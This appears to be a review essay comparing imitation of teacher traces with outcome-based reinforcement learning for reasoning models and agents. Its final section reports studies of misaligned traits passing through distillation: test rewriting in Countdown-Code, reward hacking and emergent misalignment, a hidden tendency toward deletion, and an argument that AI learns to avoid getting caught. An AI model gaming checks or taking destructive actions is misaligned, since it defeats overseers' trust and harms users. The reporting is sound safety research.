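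*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of that failure to training with a single fixed prompt. With more varied prompts and reasoning traces in the training data, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on similar tests. In Cetin, Zhao and Tang's *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes in Countdown itself scored 50.8%, while a student that had only copied traces on mathematics and programming problems scored 49.2%. Copying can therefore transfer to a new task, and the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is too sweeping.

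Combining known steps in new ways seems to be harder. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, trained models to apply 24 functions to strings of text, nesting them as in f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). The models first learned from correct traces by SFT and then from outcome rewards. The accuracies on chains of three functions, in percent, were:

| Functions shown in the SFT traces | Training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
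|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | SFT | 83 | 22 |
| All 24 | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 98 | 55 |
| 20 of 24 | SFT | 84 | 15 |
| 20 of 24 | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 96 | 36 |

After copying demonstrations, the students reproduced familiar chains fairly well but mostly failed when the same functions appeared in a new arrangement. Kong and colleagues think this is because a demonstration usually shows each step next to the same neighbours, so the student can't tell which steps belong together. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model tries variations and learns which still work.

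Accuracy on new combinations also depended on the SFT traces. It was 19 points lower when the traces left out four of the 24 functions, even though reinforcement learning used all 24.

Starting from the same SFT model, 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on new four-function chains from 4.8% to 14.8%, while the same number of steps on three-function chains raised it to 42.6%. This is good evidence that practice on combinations helps, but weaker evidence that learning from rewards is better than copying demonstrations, because the outcome-trained models had extra training after SFT. In Zhang and colleagues' equal-compute comparison on word problems, heavy outcome training also did better on problems longer than any in the demonstrations.

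### Strong teachers and small students

A model that solves problems better isn't always a better teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models of up to about 3 billion parameters often learned more from short traces or smaller teachers than from the long traces of the strongest teachers. Misspecification may be part of the reason, since a small student can't reproduce everything a strong teacher does.

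A reasoning trace may also leave out the teacher's best reasoning. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that letting a teacher think more lowered its student's success rate on web tasks from 41.5% to 24.4%. The researchers suspect that the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote down only a summary, which left the student less to learn from.

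Unfamiliar style seems to be another obstacle. *TraceForge* (2026) kept a strong teacher's answers to programming problems but replaced its reasoning with traces written in the style of the student's own model family. This raised the student's scores on two tests by 3.7 and 7.1 points. In another comparison, two students trained on the same answers but with differently written traces scored 59.2% and 3.7% on one test. The lower score suggests that the traces had broken the student, so this isn't a typical teacher–student gap. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) builds the traces from the student's own attempts, which worked better for four students than training on answers alone or on the original attempts.

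Cetin and colleagues instead train the teacher to be understood. Their *reinforcement-learned teacher* sees both the problem and its solution and only has to write an explanation connecting them. Its reward has two parts:

r = [average log π_S(solution) + α · lowest log π_S(solution)] − λ · [average KL + α · highest KL].

In the first part, π_S(solution) is the probability the student gives each token of the solution after reading the explanation. If this were the whole reward, the teacher could just repeat the solution. The second part prevents this by comparing the teacher's probabilities for each token of the explanation with those of the student, which hasn't seen the solution. It penalises steps that only make sense if the answer is already known, a fault that Kaur and colleagues found in self-distillation from known solutions. The lowest and highest values are included because an average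 could mask one incomprehensible step, and the weights α and λ set how much each term counts.

Every explanation gets a useful score, even for problems the teacher could never solve, so the exploration problem largely disappears. Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher this way and compared its explanations with R1's traces, which another model had tidied up. Averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the students scored:

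| Student | Examples | Taught by R1 | Taught by the 7-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 17,000 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion | 1,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32 billion | 17,000 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The smallest lead, for the larger student with 17,000 examples, is one AIME problem, two MATH-500 problems and three GPQA questions. The leads with 1,000 examples are more convincing. It is also remarkable that such a small teacher could compete with R1, though initial fine-tuning on an open set of reasoning traces helped it.

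The clearest sign that teaching and solving are different skills comes from an experiment by Cetin and colleagues. They trained a model of the same size with the usual reward for correct answers, then used its raw traces as a cold start for another copy of the original model. After reinforcement learning, that copy averaged 38.6, compared with 40.8 without a cold start and 50.5 with the specialised teacher's explanations.

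### How much of a long solution carries over

Experiments have shown that copying traces can teach a model the order of steps, the habit of returning to a mistake, and which intermediate results to work out. Puduppully and colleagues' word problems include unneeded facts, and their correct traces compute only what the question requires. Models trained on these traces almost always chose the right quantities and put them in a workable order on problems of familiar length.

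The models' traces became less reliable on longer problems. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. When the researchers changed only the quantity a problem asked for, the traces still included calculations for the original question. The apparent planning may therefore be partly a habit learned from the training problems.

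Cutting reasoning traces short also seems to hurt the student more than removing them. In the web-agent experiment, removing the teacher's reasoning lowered the student's success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%, while cutting off each block of reasoning after 250 characters instead lowered it to 26.8%. A student trained on incomplete reasoning probably learns to write incomplete reasoning itself.

*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) avoided this problem by training only on the answer. The student model read the beginning of a trace and learned to match the answer the original model gave after the full trace. With a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school mathematics from 54.7% to 86.3%, showing that much of the usual trace was unnecessary. But on a harder set of problems, with up to 8,192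 tokens allowed, the same training lowered accuracy from 34.2% to 24.2%.

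## Copied trajectories in agents that act over many steps

Copying a teacher is harder for agents that repair code, work in a terminal, shop on websites or do household tasks than for models that solve mathematics problems, because an agent's actions change the problem it is working on. An agent that deletes the wrong file at step 5 of a software project faces a different task at step 6. Agents' mistakes take them into situations that the teacher never recorded, and they also have to decide for themselves when to stop.

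### Turning a teacher's attempts into training data

Developers usually record a strong model working on many tasks. *SWE-smith* (2025) supplies 50,000 programming tasks for this purpose, taken from 128 GitHub repositories. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write code that reproduces the results of machine learning papers. Their software collected papers from major conferences, wrote a marking scheme for each and blocked access to the official code. They then recorded thousands of attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and used a judge model's scores to decide which to keep.

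*Search More, Think Less* capped its web-search trajectories at 64,000 tokens and kept the shortest when several attempts at a task succeeded. This removes aimless searching, but a short success is less likely to show the student how to recover from a mistake.

Some tasks allow a stricter filter. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) worked on a system that turns a request in ordinary language into a formal plan. At each step, an "orchestrator" chooses which of 21 agents should work on the plan next, most of which each repair one kind of error. They recorded GPT-5-mini as the orchestrator, kept only the attempts that ended in a plan a formal checker accepted, and trained a small model to make the same choices. The small model succeeded at least as often as GPT-5-mini and cut the cost of orchestration from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. An attempt can succeed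 despite a pointless repair, so Mangannavar and colleagues overstate their case when they call every choice in an accepted attempt demonstrably correct.

As in expert iteration, such filters bring outcomes into the training data.

An agent's trajectory mixes the teacher's text with text from the environment, such as error messages and web pages. Liu and colleagues compute the loss only on the teacher's actions, so the student receives error messages as input but doesn't learn to generate them. The orchestrator's loss covers even less, a single token per decision.

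Trajectories can also be longer than the student's *context window*, the amount of text it can read at once. Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of each piece. If a trajectory has 500 steps and the window fits this opening plus 100 steps, an overlap of 20 gives pieces covering steps 1–100, 81–180, 161–260, 241–340, 321–420 and 401–500. The student trains on every action with the paper in context. But if the teacher's decision at step 200 explains its action at step 450, the last piece omits that decision, and the student has to infer the reason from the recent steps.

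### How far into a trajectory to copy

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, asked how much of each trajectory a student needs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 59,407 attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at tasks in a computer terminal, in four separate runs, changing only where they cut off each trajectory. They then gave every model eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of practical jobs such as getting an old program to compile.

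| Tokens copied per trajectory | Training hours on four GPUs | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10.2 | 78 | 24 | 4 |
| 8,192 | 21.7 | 97 | 25 | 8 |
| 12,288 | 35.4 | 111 | 29 | 9 |
| 16,384 | 50.8 | 110 | 26 | 9 |

Tripling the cutoff from 4,096 to 12,288 tokens produced 42% more successes. The last increase took 43% more training time but produced no more successes overall.

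The total is nearly the same in the last two rows, but results on individual tasks changed considerably: 11 tasks gained 18 successes between them, and 13 lost 19. On a task to modernise a Fortran build, where the build has to fail before the agent can repair it, successes rose from three to seven in eight attempts. On an exercise with the version-control program Git, they fell from seven to three. A difference of one or two successes on a task could be chance, but these two are larger.

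Dang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in persistence. Models trained on only the openings of trajectories tended to give up too early, while the model with the longest cutoff often continued for too long. When it failed a web-scraping task, it had often written a working script and noticed a small formatting flaw, then kept making corrections or broke the script. The model trained on 8,192 tokens solved this task in all eight attempts, and the one trained on 16,384 solved it in five. The 16,384-token model probably continued too long because the recordings show the teacher continuing but not how it judged that more work was needed.

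The researchers also say that longer copying teaches agents to recover from errors, because successes that followed an error message rose from 61 to 83. But successes without an error also rose, from 17 to 27, so the share that involved a recovery fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. The Fortran task is better evidence because every success there required a recovery.

Dang and colleagues then tried training in two stages. The first used all the trajectories up to 8,192 tokens. The second used only the long ones, up to 16,384 tokens, and kept the 75% whose later parts were most predictable to the first-stage model. This raised the number of successes from 110 to 126. Choosing the predictable trajectories contributed little to the gain. A second stage on all the long trajectories reached 123 successes, and one on a random 75% reached 122. The two-stage models also trained for two extra epochs, which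 may explain part of the gain.

Selection mattered more when the researchers kept only a quarter of the long trajectories and stopped at 12,288 tokens. Training on the most predictable quarter led to 125 successes, compared with 116 for a random quarter and 108 for the least predictable quarter. But at 16,384 tokens, the model trained on the least predictable 75% solved 30 different tasks at least once, while the model trained on the most predictable 75% solved 26. The more reliable model solved a narrower range of problems, as with pass@k in mathematics.

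### Copying and reinforcement learning in software repair

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in software projects. An agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Three papers describe agents trained for this by copying alone: *SWE-smith*; *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2; and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), whose agent is called Scale-SWE. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that the company and Agentica trained by reinforcement learning alone.

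| Agent | Parameters | Training | Problems solved in one attempt, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith's agent | 32 billion | Copying | 40.2 |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 42.2 |
| SERA | 32 billion | Copying | 54.2 |
| Scale-SWE | 30 billion | Copying | 64.0 |

The table doesn't show that copying is the better method. Scale-SWE came out seven months after DeepSWE and started from a different model, which solved 22.0% before training. The three copying agents are nearly the same size, yet their scores differ by up to 24 points, so the tasks, teacher and starting model can matter more than the choice between copying and reinforcement learning.

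*SERA*'s score also depends on the context window, falling to 49.5% when the agent can read only 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000. *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that extra trajectories improved larger models more than smaller ones. In a controlled comparison, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* found that training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on the much smaller SWE-Gym, and attributes this to SWE-smith's artificial tasks.

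SWE-smith's agent and DeepSWE have the closest scores, only ten problems apart. But DeepSWE started from Qwen3-32B, which is newer than the Qwen2.5-32B behind SWE-smith's agent and should have helped it. SWE-smith's developers had a limited budget and didn't try reinforcement learning. DeepSWE's ability also didn't come only from learning from outcomes, because Qwen3-32B could already reason at length before DeepSWE's training began.

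DeepSWE solved 71.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, and it scored 59% with extra computation at test time. To find out whether reinforcement learning had added any of those solutions, researchers would need the same 16-attempt result for Qwen3-32B before training and for a copy trained on a teacher's trajectories.

The costs differ more clearly. *SERA* took 40 GPU days and $2,000, including generating its data. Blockchain.News' *DeepSWE*, a short news article, reports that DeepSWE trained for six days on 64 GPUs, or 384 GPU days. At SERA's price of about $50 per GPU day, that would cost roughly $19,000. SERA's total excludes the cost of training its teacher, as such figures usually do.

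*SERA* also estimates that its method matches SkyRL, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, at 26 times lower cost, and SWE-smith, another copying method, at 57 times lower cost. Both estimates come from curves fitted to SERA's own results, so they are less certain than the $2,000 figure. Training an agent for a single code repository takes about 8,000 trajectories, which cost $1,300, or 16 cents each.

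### A teacher that follows the student through its turns

*Dense Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In this method, the teacher scores the student's own attempts. A student with 1.7 billion parameters solved 5.8% of the tasks before training and 36.4% afterwards. Its teacher, Qwen3-32B, solved 49.3%.

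The researchers then tested which of the teacher's corrections were useful. They restored the environment to a turn in one of the student's attempts and let the same student continue for three turns, once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and once without. They called the hint useful if the teacher gave the continuation with the hint a higher average log-probability per token. The hint brought no gain in 37% of 286 comparisons. Disagreement between teacher and student at a turn was only weakly related to how much a hint helped there, and the hint helped most at the turn with the largest disagreement in only a third of the trajectories.

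This measure is the teacher's own likelihood, which may have little to do with whether the student completes the task. It can count a hint as useless when the hint leads to success by a route the teacher wouldn't have taken, or as useful when it leads to a familiar dead end. Chance also affects the 37%, since about half the comparisons would have been at or below zero even if the hints had made no difference. The hints therefore helped on average, and some of the apparent failures may be noise.

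Sun and colleagues used these findings to build LENS-OPD, a method that gradually lengthens the student's attempts, and does so faster when the student is catching up with the teacher. In each attempt, it finds the turn where the student and teacher disagree most and tests a hint there. If the teacher prefers the continuation with the hint, the student learns to act the same way without it, with more weight on the tokens where the teacher confidently disagrees.

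The table compares its success rates with those of two earlier methods. TCOD also lengthens the attempts, but on a fixed schedule. FutureBridge tests the teacher's guidance on later turns. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld consists of simple science experiments in text form.

| | ALFWorld, 1.7B student | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 4B | ScienceWorld, 1.7B | ScienceWorld, 4B |
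|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.8 | 37.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 13.9 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 36.4 | 42.8 | 9.6 | 18.8 | 14.3 | 20.5 |
| TCOD, lengthening attempts | 42.6 | 51.7 | 7.4 | 20.4 | 15.4 | 23.3 |
| FutureBridge | 38.2 | 45.2 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 7.7 | 26.8 |
| LENS-OPD | 47.9 | 52.4 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Teacher | 49.3 | 49.3 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 |

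LENS-OPD beat plain distillation in every column, but FutureBridge beat LENS-OPD in two. On ALFWorld with the larger student, the simple schedule scored within a point of LENS-OPD. Reversing TCOD's order, so that it worked from late turns to early ones, lowered the smaller student's ALFWorld score to 31.5%. A similar order had worked very well for Salimans and Chen in Montezuma's Revenge, but they trained on game scores, while TCOD's student learned only from its teacher.

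When Sun and colleagues tested hints at the last turn instead of the turn with the largest disagreement, success on familiar ALFWorld tasks fell by 7.2 points. Disagreement is therefore still useful for choosing where to test a hint, even though it poorly predicts the hint's value. Their main ablations don't include a version that accepts every hint, so we can't tell from them how much the test itself adds.

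A further experiment gives stronger support to outcome training. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld with GRPO for 150 steps. It solved about 72% of the tasks, far more than the 32-billion-parameter teacher without this training. Plain distillation raised a 3-billion-parameter student from 12.9% to 40.4% on familiar tasks, closing less than half of the gap to its teacher, and LENS-OPD raised it to 46.3%. The experiment did not include the same 3-billion-parameter model trained directly with GRPO for comparison.

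Robots offer a clearer view of the two methods in sequence. Zhong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-OPD*, trained a model that receives camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The student first cloned one demonstration per task. It then practised in simulation while a teacher trained by reinforcement learning scored its actions, and finally it learned from task success with GRPO. The success rates on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, were:

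| Training so far | Average of four task groups | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One cloned demonstration per task | 48.9 | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 87.4 | 78.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 90.2 |
| Teacher | 93.9 | 90.7 |

The gains were largest on the longest tasks, as one would expect if small errors were taking the cloned policy into situations it had never seen. Distillation also reached almost 80% on those tasks in 50 steps, not counting the teacher's training, while GRPO alone needed about 150. But Zhong and colleagues don't report training the student on recordings of the same teacher, so some of the improvement could come from having a much better teacher than one demonstration, and not from practising in states the student reached itself.

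In a harder test with two-armed robots, the student still needed practice despite having more demonstrations. Cloning 1,000 demonstrations per task gave a success rate of only 45.2%, and distillation raised it to 71.1%, close to the teacher's 74.0%. In a task where the robot hits a block with a hammer, forward KL divergence cut the success rate by more than half early in training, while reverse KL raised it steadily. This is the opposite of what Zhao, Xie and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to forward KL making the student copy the teacher's uncertainty in states the teacher had rarely visited.

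Cloning also damaged skills outside the training tasks. As the cloned model improved on its target tasks, its success at handling unfamiliar objects fell almost to zero. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation largely avoided this, probably because both train on actions the model already tends to take.

### Tasks that take hours

Reproducing a research paper can take an agent more than 12 hours, which is too long to repeat thousands of times for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues therefore limited KLong's practice attempts to two hours at first, then raised the limit to four and finally six. A judge model scored the code written by then against the paper's marking scheme. KLong could earn partial credit for unfinished work, so its rewards were less sparse than a single pass or fail.

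Its scores on PaperBench, a test with 20 papers, were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Copying Claude's trajectories, in overlapping pieces | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the teacher | 69.8 |

Copying accounted for 17.3 points of the improvement and reinforcement learning for 6.7. Copying also increased the agent's work on each paper from about 115 responses over an hour and a half to about 733 responses over nearly nine hours. As in the terminal study, the student learned from its teacher to keep working. After reinforcement learning, KLong outscored Claude on 8 of the 20 papers, though scores on single papers probably vary a lot between attempts.

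Liu and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning without the copied trajectories, or further copying with the same compute. Their results fit the view that copying is a starting point for outcome training, but more or better trajectories might have achieved the same.

The added reinforcement learning had little clear effect on other kinds of task. The agent solved 314 of 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, 8 of 48 on a hard set of terminal tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 on a security test, up from 15. In a set of machine learning competitions, it gained a gold and a bronze medal but lost another bronze. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

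There is little public evidence about tasks of this length, because few academic groups can afford such experiments and leading laboratories disclose little about how they train their agents. Anthropic hasn't published the details of Claude's training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour that KLong copied came from outcome rewards, which limits what anyone can conclude from KLong.

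## Whether aims are copied along with skills

KLong learned from Claude to keep working for hours. A student that copies its teacher's way of working may also copy its teacher's aims. Here, a system has an *aim* if it reliably picks actions that lead to a certain result, even when the usual route is blocked. A long task gives such a system more chances to find another route, including routes its developers would forbid.

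### Byrnes's argument and a reply

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that imitation and outcome training lead to very different aims. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An AI that could found companies or invent new sciences wouldn't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is *consequentialism*, in which the system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. The other is that the system imitates skilled people.

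Byrnes argues that a consequentialist system is ruthless by default because its search takes whatever route scores best. If its developers penalise lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. An imitator isn't ruthless by default, since it copies people who aren't ruthless.

Byrnes believes that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, mostly in pretraining, and cites Yue and colleagues' pass@k results in support. This doesn't reassure him, because he thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years, then checking whether they had developed new sciences, as humanity did. They would need some way to select which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection would have to depend on consequences, and that over time it would outweigh whatever the models had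 copied. He worries most about future systems, which his essay *Foom & Doom 2* describes as more like MuZero, a reinforcement learning program that plans ahead, than like language models.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that people pursue goals too, so a good enough copy of them would also do so, but with human social instincts to restrain it. Suppose a student model trains on recordings of people leaving a building by the left-hand door. It could learn to go left or to get out, since the recordings fit both. If some recordings also show people finding the door locked and trying another, going left no longer fits, and the student has to learn something closer to the aim. The recordings also show restraint, since nobody in them smashes a window to get out.

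Byrnes answered that language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not at imitating the learning in between, at least for subjects outside their training data. Neither side has an experiment that settles this. Both assume that an imitator resembles whoever it copies, and Byrnes's argument that imitators are mild depends on the demonstrators being human. The models distilled from R1 copied a model that had learned much of its reasoning from outcomes, so whether they are mild depends on what a teacher model passes on.

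### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
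2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

The result depended partly on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves, the target animal, in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT instead, the figure reached 97.9%.

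Nief and colleagues conclude, however, that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small correction to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of the correction, called its rank. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins didn't pass on at all. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. The wolf student's 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they removed the default prompt it had seen in training.

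Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a reason to be less relaxed. Let s* be the prompt that gave the teacher its preference. If the untrained model tries to predict the teacher's numbers under some other prompt s, its average loss is

constant + KL( p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s) ),

where p is the model's distribution over answers. The KL divergence is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so in theory the numbers alone identify that prompt. Hu, Koyejo and Potts built a search method that looks for it, and in 18 of 20 runs it produced a prompt that named the right animal.

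The method sometimes worked even on data that had failed to change the student, so the information was present in the data. Some models that had seemed immune acquired the preference when the researchers trained only the part that converts tokens into numbers, or added meaningless tokens to the prompt. A student that does not acquire a hidden trait under one training setup may therefore acquire it under another.

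The trait passes on most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model, though Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite work in which it passed between different models when the training questions were broader. This suggests that much of the signal depends on how a particular network stores information rather than on what the numbers mean. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) offer some support in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, where adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama.

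### An agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a potentially harmful preference for deleting things passes from a teacher model to a student. They trained the teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, such as a spammer's account. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers removed every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "wipe" or used a destructive tool, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

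The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the file or do something reversible. In one version, it only wrote a plan. In another, it could investigate for several turns and its actions took effect. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion. The figures are percentages.

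| Model | Destructive first action, plan only | Destructive first action, several turns | Attempts that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The controls show that part of the effect in the plan-only test came from the teachers' planning style rather than a tendency to delete. The teachers wrote short plans in which they committed immediately to one action, and students that copied this style sometimes chose a destructive one. When the agents could investigate first, the control students rarely began with a destructive action, but the deleting teacher's student still did so in a quarter of attempts.

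The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the plan-only test, three training runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The result for a Qwen student of the Llama teacher rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. This is weak evidence of transfer between model families, because the random-task control produced a larger rise without any deletion bias.

Dang, Xie and Younis couldn't identify what transmitted the preference. They checked the filtered plans with a second language model, which flagged only 1 in 1,200. The plans even used slightly more cautious actions than the reversible-action teacher's did, so copying the visible choices should have made the student safer. The filter is one possible cause, because it removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, depending on the run, but almost none of the controls'. The selection of tasks that remained may therefore have carried information.

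Students nearly always complied when a task explicitly forbade destruction, so whatever they had acquired was weaker than a determination to delete. The training had changed what they did when their instructions left the choice open, which happens often on long tasks.

### Copying examples of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to reward. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on written examples of it. In one, the user asks for a haiku and says that the number of nature words will count towards the grade, and the answer begins with "tree" five times in a row. The researchers filtered out any example with harmful behaviour, but the model still misbehaved in unrelated areas, according to a review of earlier work in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026). Researchers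 call this spread *emergent misalignment* and first saw it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether copying small hacks leads to serious ones. Its tasks describe how a program will calculate the model's reward and make clear that the available hack is forbidden. In one, a drone earns a point for every hot spot it finds after a fire and carries a welding torch that could create more. After fine-tuning on hacks that caused only minor harm, GPT-4.1 successfully hacked 78% of the tasks where hacking required serious harm, up from 28%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini changed less. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the model may have partly learned how to win this kind of exercise.

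Other models are less prone to this spread. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that after SFT on coding hacks, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models extended the habit to new problems much more readily than Qwen3 models did. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment and found consistent emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but in only 2 of 12 open models. The misalignment appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and stopping earlier prevented it while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. Long fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, which can also spoil a cold start, seems to contribute.

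Outcome training can spread misconduct further than copying does. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) reports that GRPO with a language model as the grader produced stronger misalignment than SFT on a matched number of samples. GRPO needed a short warm-up because the models rarely produced the rewarded behaviour on their own.

### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

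Filtering by outcome removes hacked answers, but the reasoning behind the remaining answers may still lean towards hacking. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on short programming problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to pass the tests at any cost, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples without the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before training. A control model, trained on honest answers with the instruction still in place, hacked less often than before.

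The reasoning traces probably explain much of this. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a special case to pass it, but wrote a correct program. Training on such a trace reinforces writing the correct program, but also makes the model more likely to consider a special case next time.

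Subliminal learning could also have contributed, because teacher and student were the same model. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when the instruction stayed in place, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on a shared base. They didn't train a student on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of whether the traces were responsible, and they studied only one kind of task.

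### Loopholes found by the teacher

A student that only copies doesn't search for loopholes in a reward, but it may copy those its teacher has already found. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) traces how one such loophole passes from teacher to student. In its version of the Countdown puzzle, the model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test that checks it, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer.

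The researchers collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. About 1.2% of the kept traces, or fewer than 200, contained a hack. The filter couldn't remove these because hacked solutions also passed the test.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO and no SFT, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't cheated, fine-tuned them on the o4-mini traces, and put them through the same reinforcement learning. Right after SFT, these models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and some smaller models cheated only a little.

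The teacher also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had copied o4-mini, nearly always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found a loophole through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

When the researchers removed every hacked trace before SFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during the same reinforcement learning, and it solved more puzzles honestly than under any other remedy they tried. This is strong evidence that the copied hacks caused the cheating. The remedy depends on recognising hacks reliably, which is easy in Countdown but often hard in an agent's work on a large software project.

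A developer's choice between the two methods depends a lot on whether outcome training will follow. After copying alone, the cheating in Countdown-Code was almost invisible, so testing the student at that stage would have missed it. But a cold start on the same traces introduced a loophole that reinforcement learning could then reinforce, and that most of the models hadn't found by themselves. Developers who use a cold start therefore have more reason to check how the teacher succeeded and to test the student again after reinforcement learning.

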